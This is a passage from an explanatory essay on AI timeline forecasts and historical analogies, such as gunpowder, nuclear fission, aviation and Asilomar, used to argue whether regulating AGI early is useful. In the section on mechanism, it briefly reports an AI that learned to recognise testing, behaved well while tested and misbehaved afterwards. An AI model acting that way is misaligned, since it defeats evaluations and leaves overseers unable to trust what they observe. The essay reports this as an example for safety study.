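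Christiano's forecasts are hard to compare because the milestone changed. In March he wrote that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2019 and 2021, apparently meaning that AI had advanced faster than in about nine in ten of the futures he had imagined. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development. By superintelligence he meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that humans would have little chance of controlling them. This milestone is more extreme than transformative AI, and its date is earlier. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

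The milestone Erdil is predicting may have changed too. In 2025 he told Patel that AI would be able to do "literally everything" a remote worker can do around 2045. In another interview around the same time he said 30 years, so his estimate varied between interviews. His latest figure is for "full automation". If that includes physical work, his forecast has shifted by much more than five years.

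His co-founder at the time, Tamay Besiroglu, explained why they expected such a long wait. AI had gained one big new ability about every three years, such as mastering complex games or using language fluently, and each had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in training computation. They thought AI still needed several more, including the ability to pursue a goal over a long period. But computation could grow only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before it used up a sizeable share of the world's output.

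Besiroglu also said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an unfamiliar new video game that nobody had written about. In November 2026 Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the following year, yet his median is still 2040. Either he never gave that test as much weight as Besiroglu did, or it has come to seem less important as AI gets close to passing it.

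### Predictions that were too early

AI researchers have a long history of expecting too much too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both men were among the most accomplished AI researchers of their time, so ignorance of the subject does not explain their mistakes.

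In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, whether the author was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

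This is good evidence that a date about 20 years away may reflect habit more than knowledge. It is weaker evidence that such dates are always too early, because most of the 95 dates were still in the future in 2012 and people who publish predictions are probably bolder than those who don't. Median forecasts from large surveys avoid the second problem because the organisers choose whom to ask.

Some recent predictions have also been too early. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and gives reasons for doubting the prediction.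 By December 2026 AI had reached that standard in mathematics, but there was no sign that it had done so in most disciplines. Progress has also been somewhat slower than the very fast pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

### Predictions that were too late

On specific tests, recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers thought AI would be able to write a high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022.

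In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. According to Hadshar, they spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise among the tournament's 172 questions would prove little, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress.

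In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved about a year later. The experts were right to think it more likely than not, but they seem to have expected a much longer wait. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 6% in the first year.

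The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In the spring of 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected models to reach 8 hours at the same reliability in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. METR's November results suggest that both dates are too late. If reliability falls with task length as it did for Mythos, a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability means roughly 5 to 7 hours at 80%. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

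The panel's members have underestimated AI on tests, which is a reason to move their 2050 median somewhat earlier and widen its range. But it doesn't justify a specific correction, such as a decade or two, because a test has a fixed target that companies can train models to reach. AGI as the panel defines it requires success in every office occupation, including those where AI is weakest, so the last few abilities could delay it for years after AI has mastered every popular benchmark. People also don't always underestimate progress on specific tests, as Simon's chess forecast, which was too early, shows.

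### Interests, selection and mood

People who run AI companies benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that AGI is close. NDTV reports that Sam Altman expected superintelligence by about 2028, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be better than people at almost everything not much later than 2027. These predictions have some value because both men see models before the public does, but they deserve the kind of discount an investor would apply to a chief executive's sales forecast. Interests can also favour long timelines, as with LeCun, who is building an alternative to language models.

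Employees are also self-selected. People who think AGI is near have more reason to join a leading AI company than people who think it is centuries away. Anthropic's comparison shows that this effect is hard to separate from inside knowledge. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of Americans who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Experience with AI may explain part of the gap, but staff are still far more confident than other regular users.

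IT之家 notes that staff have larger budgets for using AI and often try unreleased models. TecnoAndroid replies that if this access explained the gap, staff and the public would also disagree about what AI can do today, and they mostly don't. The argument is reasonable, but staff also see how much each new model improves on the last. They could therefore have good reasons to expect faster progress while agreeing with the public about what AI can do now.

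Forecasters influence each other too. Wiblin said in July that his timelines had shortened by about a year in 2026, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely, "at least the ones who I read". These people read the same blogs and study the same METR chart, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent forecasters. However, the experts on the panel do not seem to simply follow each other. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

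Expectations across the field also swing. After OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Enthusiasts hoped that training on mathematics and programming would make models better at everything else. That hope faded in the second half of 2025, because the same models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. 80,000 Hours adds that inference scaling looked too expensive to continue for long. Within a year, Metaculus users moved their median forecast 28 months later. Then coding agents improved, and between late February and 15 March 2026 Metaculus users moved their median seven months earlier, from April 2033 to September 2032.

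Some of this movement was a sensible response to evidence. But Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose steadily throughout the period of pessimism, which suggests that people overreacted in at least one direction. The medians from November 2025 and March 2026 differ partly because of the forecasters' moods.

### Why builders may be poor forecasters

Weather forecasters become accurate because they make a prediction every day and soon find out whether it was right. AI researchers quickly learn whether a model trains properly or a program works, but they get hardly any feedback on forecasts that span decades. Nobody can practise predicting the arrival of AGI, because it will happen only once, if at all.

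The date also depends on factors that researchers do not study, such as chip production, investment and regulation. Many researchers also seem not to have settled views. In the 2023 survey, a change of wording moved the median date by 69 years. Their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, about a year later.

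Technical knowledge still helps with some questions. Researchers are well placed to judge whether a known method has a particular flaw, which is closer to what the AAAI asked. The experts in the 2022 tournament were also less wrong about the mathematics contest than the superforecasters. In 2026, though, the superforecasters had the earlier and apparently better forecast for 8-hour tasks. Superforecasters are skilled at weighing evidence and expressing uncertainty, but they earned their reputations mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or two, and neither they nor the experts have a record of predicting when anything like AGI will arrive.

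### How much weight a median deserves

The panel's median is useful evidence against the view that AGI is almost certain within five years. It deserves more weight than a chief executive's date because the panelists come from many fields, most of them do not work for companies that sell AI, and the definition is precise. But it is not conclusive, because the panelists answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic, and their shorter-term forecasts had already proved too cautious. A sceptic can cite it as support for the second premise of the argument from distance, provided they also quote the rest of the distribution.

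A legislature deciding when to regulate needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before a rule could take effect, and the median is the wrong number for that. Moving the median from 2047 to 2050 may hardly change that chance, and people with very different medians can give similar chances of early arrival. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Erdil's median is six years later than Alexander's, but he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert within about three years.

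The early part of a forecast also matters because much smarter AI may soon follow AGI. The same Astral Codex Ten essay gives even odds that less than four years will pass between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. A government that began writing rules only when AGI appeared might therefore have little time to finish them.

Medians also obscure these early chances because they don't reflect how strongly a minority disagrees. Suppose eight experts give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2032 and two give it 60%. The median answer is 5%, but the average is 16%. Nobody knows in advance which experts are right, so for a serious risk the average is usually the better guide. Experts disagree so much about AI that anyone who reads only the median may badly underestimate the chance of an early arrival.

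On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should give early dates more attention than their probability alone suggests. If AGI comes soon, the world will have changed less, so it is easier to choose measures that fit, and the danger is probably greater because people will have had less time to prepare. Legislators have a further reason to focus on early dates, because a government that does nothing this year can still act later if AGI is 25 years away, but may not get another chance if it is three years away. This does not show that any particular rule is justified, but a sceptic who relies on surveys has to show that the chance of early arrival is small, which does not follow from a median of 2050.

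## The gunpowder analogy and other historical comparisons

The third premise of the argument from distance is that people can do little that is useful so early. Even a legislator who accepts that AGI might arrive soon can doubt that a rule written today would do any good. Defenders of the premise rely mostly on comparisons with older technologies, the most detailed of which is the story of the gunpowder engineer.

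### The engineer of Constantinople

The story comes from a comment by Dionysus, which Alexander reprinted on Astral Codex Ten in 2021. It is set in Constantinople in 1400, where a military engineer knows that gunpowder weapons have become more powerful, reliable and portable over the past two centuries. He climbs onto a soapbox and warns that these weapons will soon be able to blow up an entire city, and that civilisation will end if everyone keeps using them. He wants the citizens to form a Gunpowder Safety Committee to reduce the risk of "superexplosions".

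Dionysus accepts that the engineer has noticed something real, because nuclear weapons can destroy cities and a nuclear war might end civilisation. But the committee can achieve nothing, because nobody in 1400 has discovered uranium or knows what an isotope is. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who first explained nuclear fission, will live five centuries later. A rocket that carries tons of explosive for thousands of miles is fantasy. A more sensible engineer tells the first one to think about cannon, which can already batter down most city walls and may soon threaten those of Constantinople.

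The story combines four claims: the trend was real, nobody could know when it would lead to city-destroying weapons, nobody knew how such weapons would work, and a nearer danger was more urgent. The committee would have been useless because nobody knew how the weapons would work. It could have made rules only about gunpowder, and nuclear weapons get their energy from a different source. Not knowing the date would not have made the committee useless by itself, since people build flood defences without knowing when a flood will come.

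The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of gunpowder. Gunpowder is normally three quarters saltpetre, a scarce mineral. According to *Saltpeter*, a review of David Cressy's history of the substance, the government of Charles I struggled in the 1630s to collect 288 tons of it a year. That was enough for nearly 400 tons of powder, so at a rough estimate England would have needed about 50 years to make enough gunpowder to match the energy of one atomic bomb.

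The sensible engineer was right about the nearer danger. Ottoman cannon broke through the walls of Constantinople in 1453, and the city fell. But even this danger was half a century away in 1400, and strengthening the walls or training their own cannon makers could have helped the Byzantines. In 1452 the emperor could not afford to keep Orban, a Hungarian gun founder, who then built an enormous cannon for the sultan. A distant danger can therefore be worth preparing for if people know how it will work.

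### The pile of rocks

Another of Alexander's readers, Deiseach, imagined a Stone Age man who stacks a few rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Dubai (now the Burj Khalifa). Both are towers, so he concludes that he only needs a lot more rocks. He is wrong, because no pile of rocks can be that tall and slender. His descendants will first have to invent metallurgy, high-strength steel, algebra and mechanics. Deiseach adds that the chemistry of iron ore, which makes the skyscraper possible, seems at first unrelated to building towers.

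The gunpowder story and the rock pile support different premises. The engineer in the gunpowder story is right that city-destroying weapons will come, but he can do nothing about them. If AI is like that, early rules are useless even though the danger is real. The man with the rocks is wrong about what his work will lead to. If AI resembles his rock pile, today's methods will never produce AGI, however much data and computing power companies add, which supports the first premise and to some extent the second.

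Two other readers argued about whether the difference matters. One said that a Stone Age man who worried about the safety of tall buildings might be right, but could do nothing about it yet. The other replied that people can always choose not to build a dangerous machine. The first answered that this assumes piling up rocks leads to skyscrapers, and that banning it would otherwise prevent nothing.

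The man piling rocks was slightly closer to building the Burj Khalifa than Deiseach suggests. Most of the tower's structure is reinforced concrete, which is largely sand and crushed stone, with steel bars inside to stop it from cracking when it bends. The builders combined an enormous amount of rock with a discovery that nobody could have guessed from piling rocks. Progress in AI since 2021 has been similar. Companies kept enlarging their networks and also added new kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

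### Replies to the comparisons

Alexander answered that the conclusions of these arguments mostly depend on whether a person compares AI with something people were right to worry about or something they were wrong to worry about. He gave an example from the same city. If AI's present harms are like fireworks that keep a Byzantine awake at night, its future harms may be like Ottoman cannon, and he should prepare for them. If the present harms are like the cannon, the future ones may be like nuclear weapons, and he should leave them alone.

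He is right that a comparison can't prove anything by itself, but people can judge how good this one is by checking whether the features that made the committee useless in 1400 are also present in AI.

One such feature, which a reader pointed out, is that gunpowder will never design a nuclear bomb, while a sufficiently capable neural network might design a better neural network. This was speculation in 2021, but METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is now speeding up AI research. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He conceded that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that a system able to "automate the process of automation" would be different in kind.

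The difference is partly one of degree, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But it still weakens the comparison, since people in 1400 had to make every missing discovery at human speed.

Another of Deiseach's objections to worrying about the distant future was that someone being bitten by an ordinary dog has no time to think about a fifty-foot dog with three heads. That makes sense for one person, but governments employ many people, and Bourgon told the committee that "we're allowed to have many problems at once". The objection is stronger where the same few experts would have to write the rules for both present and future dangers.

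### How governments controlled gunpowder

Governments controlled gunpowder and its ingredients early in its history. Chinese armies were using it in war by the tenth century, and the oldest surviving formula dates from 1044. In 1067 the Song dynasty banned private trade in sulphur and saltpetre. It forbade sales across the border with the rival Liao state in 1073, and in 1076 it barred people in two northern regions from selling either substance to foreigners.

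These measures probably delayed the spread of gunpowder but did not prevent it. The Jin, who ruled a northern state, attacked the Song capital in 1126 and returned months later with bombs made by captured Song craftsmen. By 1280 people in the Middle East and Europe had the formula. Korea could not make its own gunpowder until the 1370s, when Ch'oe Musŏn bribed a Chinese merchant to reveal the secret.

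English governments worried more about having too little gunpowder than about its danger. In 1515 Henry VIII commissioned a German, Hans Wolf, to gather saltpetre wherever he could find it in England. Up to 90% still came from abroad when Elizabeth I became queen in 1558, so her government allowed "saltpetermen" to dig in people's stables, dovecotes and cellars. Their digging supplied up to half of the country's needs by the end of her reign, but people came to hate them. One man in Oxfordshire let his workers dig up churches, and Parliament listed the saltpetermen among its grievances against Charles I. According to *Saltpeter*, the problem ended only when the East India Company began to import large amounts from India after 1660.

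Safety laws followed too, including the Gunpowder Act of 1772, which regulated how people in Great Britain made, stored and transported gunpowder. The Act came almost 500 years after a gunpowder store in the Chinese city of Yangzhou exploded, killing 100 guards and throwing debris more than five kilometres. One of Alexander's readers observed that anyone who assembles enough explosive for a record-breaking blast today will be contacted by several safety committees, which exist because of earlier disasters.

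This history shows that a Gunpowder Safety Committee in 1400 could have done useful work on gunpowder. It does not refute Dionysus's point that the committee could do nothing about nuclear weapons, since inspecting saltpetre would not have slowed research in physics. The readers' example of modern safety committees even helps the case for waiting, because those committees learned from accidents what to require.

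The method of controlling a scarce ingredient did survive. Governments now track enriched uranium for much the same reason that the Song watched saltpetre, though nobody in 1400 could have named the scarce ingredient of an atomic bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, because leading systems need huge numbers of them and few companies can make them.

### Rutherford and Szilard

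Nuclear weapons also provide the best-known example on the other side. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester on 25 years of research into turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in Nature, records his warning that hopes of getting power from this were "the merest moonshine". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported the warning in his native New Zealand under the heading "A theory exploded".

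Rutherford was right about the method he knew, which was to fire charged particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. But in the same talk he discussed the neutron, an uncharged particle that his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before. *Atomic Transmutation* predicted that the neutron would be a very powerful weapon of research.

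Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Nazi Germany to London, read about the talk in The Times the next morning. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed him, and that same day he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron made an atom release energy and more than one new neutron, each new neutron could do the same to another atom, and the reaction would grow on its own. He did not know which element would behave this way, so he wanted to test all 92 known elements, at an estimated cost of $8,000, but could not raise the money.

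Szilard understood the danger because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in June 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard heard about it in January and immediately saw that uranium might sustain his reaction. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford's talk and less than seven after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment.

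An expert's confidence that something is far off is therefore a poor guide when one new idea could change the answer. *Atomic Transmutation* gives an earlier example from 1907, when Lord Kelvin, then the most famous physicist in Britain, had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still did not believe that atoms could change into other atoms.

The episode supports thinking about a technology early more than it supports regulating it early. Szilard identified the right mechanism in 1933, but he could not have written a useful rule about uranium, because his first experiments were on other elements. His patent kept the chain reaction secret but could not stop chemists in Berlin from discovering fission and publishing the result. His later efforts at secrecy may have achieved more. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons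 without absorbing many of them. German researchers concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead.

Early research is not always safe either. If someone had given Szilard the $8,000 he sought and he had discovered in 1935 what uranium could do, Germany would have had longer to build a bomb.

### The Wright brothers and the problem of famous examples

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flight in December 1903. Wilbur recounted this in a 1908 speech and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

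Wilbur Wright had good reason to be gloomy in 1901. The brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and worked out better figures. Wilbur knew more about flying than almost anyone, but he couldn't tell that the remaining obstacle would take months to overcome instead of decades. An AI researcher struggling with continual learning may likewise overestimate or underestimate how long the problem will take to solve.

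People remember Rutherford and Wright because their mistakes are entertaining. Predictions that proved too optimistic are also easy to find. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Scientists already knew the mechanism, which powers the Sun, and governments spent heavily on fusion for the rest of the century, but they still had no fusion power station by the end of it. Davidson's attempt to count how often ambitious technologies succeed is a better guide to the odds than any of these stories, because he tried to allow for the failures.

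### Mars and the jet airliner

Sceptics about AI risk were offering their own comparisons before the gunpowder engineer analogy appeared. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody could do useful work on overcrowding there before anyone had even landed.

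Stuart Russell replied that Ng's comparison leaves out what the AI industry is trying to do. He thought a better one would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or drink when they arrived. Ng's example also assumes a long warning, because Mars would take generations to become crowded even after the first settlers landed, and everyone could watch it happen. AGI might come with much less warning, especially if far more capable systems followed it within a few years.

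In 2024, Yann LeCun compared people who urgently wanted to control AI smarter than humans to someone in 1925 demanding urgent controls on aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made such aircraft extremely safe through decades of gradual improvement, and LeCun expected the same of AI.

The dates support part of this. Frank Whittle applied for a jet engine patent in 1930, the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air because repeated pressure changes had weakened the metal of their cabins. Hardly anyone in 1925 would have thought to require a test for such weakening. Investigators found the cause by putting a Comet in a tank and pumping water in and out of the cabin until it burst.

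But governments were already regulating aircraft in 1925, and some of their rules still apply to jets. The Paris Convention of 1919 required every aircraft on an international flight to have a certificate of airworthiness and its crew to have licences. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which replaced it, kept both requirements, and neither depends on the type of engine. LeCun's comparison is therefore a good argument against writing detailed technical standards for a machine nobody has designed, but a poor one against setting up an inspectorate that can write them later.

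His comparison also depends on engineers being able to learn from crashes. After the Comet disasters killed 56 people, airlines stopped flying the aircraft until its makers had redesigned it. People who fear AGI think its first serious failure might be too large or too fast to correct.

### Two early precautions

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it matured. In July 1899, delegates to a peace conference in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". That wording was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, which the Wright brothers first flew four years later.

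The ban achieved very little, because hardly anyone could have bombed a city effectively from the air while it was in force. An American delegate, William Crozier, had insisted on the time limit because future aircraft might be accurate enough to make wars shorter and less cruel. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany and Russia did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. The delegates had foreseen the weapon and their wording still covered it, but they failed because the most powerful countries lost interest in the ban as soon as aircraft became useful. The 1907 conference also extended an older rule against bombarding undefended towns to attack "by whatever means", including from the air, and this modest part of the delegates' work lasted.

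Biologists had more success in 1975. They had recently learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

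Nobody can say whether Asilomar prevented a disaster, because most of the experiments turned out to be safer than biologists had feared. It showed that researchers could agree on precautions within two years and loosen them later without seriously harming the field, and by 1982 patients were using insulin from modified bacteria. But the biologists had advantages that people who want rules for AGI may lack. The technique already existed, relatively few laboratories used it, and most of them depended on public money. The meeting also left out the deliberate use of modified microbes as weapons, which precautions against accidents do little to prevent.

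Alexander's example of a cheap early precaution is the Y2K bug. Programmers in the 1970s could not have predicted how computers would develop by 2000, but they could see that storing a year as two digits would eventually cause trouble. A little forethought would have saved much rewriting in the late 1990s. This case is unusually favourable, since programmers knew the exact fault and date. Even so, the precaution would have cost money, because computer memory was expensive and two extra digits took up space in every record.

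### What makes a comparison fair

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any comparison with AI. Did people know how the future technology would work? How many discoveries did they still need? How much effort were they putting into it? And would a measure they could have adopted then still have applied when the technology arrived?

| Case | Mechanism known? | Discoveries missing | Effort at the time | Would an early measure have lasted? |
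|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-destroying bombs, 1400 | No | Most of physics and chemistry | None | No |
| Bombing from aircraft, 1899 | In outline | Controlled, powered flight | Small | The wording did, the agreement did not |
| Jet airliners, 1925 | In outline | A working jet engine | Small | Licences and certificates did |
| Nuclear weapons, late 1933 | Partly | Nuclear fission | Very small | Only general secrecy |
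| Modified microbes, 1975 | Yes | None | Growing | Yes, with revisions |
| AGI, 2021 | Possibly | Unknown | Billions of dollars | Some would |
| AGI, 2026 | Partly | Unknown, perhaps few | Far larger | More would |

#### Mechanism

In 2021 researchers had deep learning as a candidate method for building general intelligence, though many doubted it would be enough. They could also study small examples of some dangers. Alexander mentioned an AI, from a list kept by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test and went back to misbehaving afterwards. The engineer of 1400 had no such examples to study, because nobody could produce even a tiny nuclear explosion.

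By 2026 the same broad method had produced agents that could work for a day on some tasks, which makes it much more plausible that a later version will lead to AGI. Yet researchers still understand little of what happens inside large networks. In this respect they resemble early gunpowder makers more than nuclear physicists. *Saltpeter* quotes a complaint that English saltpetermen worked "blindly and without knowledge", but the gunpowder still worked. Regulators can test what a large network does and control what goes into it, but they can't yet inspect its design for faults as they would inspect an aircraft's.

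#### Missing discoveries

Deep learning may still be like the rock pile. Alexander thought agents might need a breakthrough to stay focused on a goal, but they have become much better at this since 2021 without one. Continual learning and learning from few examples may also improve without a breakthrough, or either could require one comparable to steel.

Sceptics can reasonably say that nobody knows how many discoveries are missing, but that does not show that many are. Szilard needed one more discovery, and it came from chemists who were not looking for it. One of Alexander's readers believed that deep learning would not lead to AGI but thought this was no reason to relax, because fundamental insights can come at any time.

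#### Effort

The gunpowder comparison was already weak in 2021 in terms of effort, and it is much weaker now. Nobody in 1400 was trying to split atoms. In 1933 Szilard could not raise $8,000 for his research, while the American bomb project later employed more than 100,000 people and finished within a few years. AI development now looks more like that project than like Szilard's research. Fusion is a reason not to rely too heavily on this comparison, since governments knew the mechanism and had plenty of money but still missed their target dates by decades. Unlike fusion, AI already earns money from unfinished versions, which pays for further attempts.

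#### Lasting measures

Whether an early measure would last depends on what it controls. A rule written in 2021 for game-playing programs such as AlphaZero would have missed the language models that became important a year later. A requirement to report very large training runs to the government would have applied to both, because it covers any type of network, whatever its purpose.

The numerical thresholds in a rule become outdated faster than its general form. Suppose a 2021 law had covered every training run above a fixed amount of computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a company just below the limit in 2026 could build a system that would have required about 240 times as much computation in 2021. The law would still have covered the leading companies, whose training runs have grown enormously, but it would have missed smaller developers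 whose systems were far more capable than any its drafters had in mind.

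## Waiting for clearer signs or acting early

The fourth premise of the argument from distance is that waiting does less harm than acting now. That depends on the rule and on whether a clear sign of danger would come early enough to act on.

### The case for waiting

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts that he and several of the state's members of Congress objected that nobody had yet observed the harms the bill addressed. They wanted evidence first, so that the rules would fit the danger, but they did not say such harms were impossible.

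The deep learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, gave a fuller argument against a proposal to license the developers of advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never be used for harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to withhold the model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. People inside a few companies would then have a far more powerful tool than everyone else. If AI became as powerful as the regulators feared, outsiders would have a strong incentive to steal the models or take over the companies and agencies that controlled them. Howard thinks this concentration of power might be impossible to undo.

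He would regulate how people use AI, mainly by making them liable for harm, and would require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose the connection. He also argues that nobody will truly understand the effects of advanced AI until someone builds it, so legislators should not rush.

Howard's argument is much stronger against licences than against a duty to report large training runs, because reporting gives nobody a monopoly. Some of his reasons are also out of date. He thought limits on computing power were unenforceable because volunteers could train models together on gaming computers, but leading developers now use vast numbers of specialised chips.

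Early rules can also lock in the wrong categories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a law that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk. Software that reads scanned forms would then face the same burden as software that decides claims. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* also argues for caution because governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups in ways that harm everyone else. Large AI companies are well placed to become such a group.

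Restrictions can delay benefits too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. This example supports their point about benefits better than the claim that rules become hard to change, because court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions.

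Erdil makes a narrower case for waiting. In his November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, which Patel hosted, he thought it was too early to pause AI development, although he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years. The episode's subtitle is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." That worry is reasonable, because a pause that most people consider pointless would be hard to maintain and harder to repeat. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even the lower probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan, so someone can oppose a pause now and still want preparations to begin.

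### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most complete case for patience in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology." A normal technology, in their sense, can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did over decades and under human control.

They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while the other two stages remain slow. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Organisations also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn each workplace separately.

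Good test results can hide these difficulties. The hospital software company Epic sold a program for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the program's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Adoption takes time even when a product works. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around production lines.

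Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. It supports the argument from distance in a different way from the first two premises, because AGI's effects could be far off even if AGI were invented soon.

Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. To stop AI-written fraud, for instance, they would improve email filters instead of trying to build a model that can't write a deceptive email. To make biological attacks harder, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on openly released models. They think nonproliferation will fail because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave society dependent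 on a few companies, so that one leaked model could defeat the system.

They also want governments to act now on measures that would help however AI develops, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But governments have done little of this either, which is a problem for their position. In May 2026 they admitted that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not known for being good at such work. They warned that if it did not improve, it might have to resort to more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

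### The economy in 2026

The economic figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

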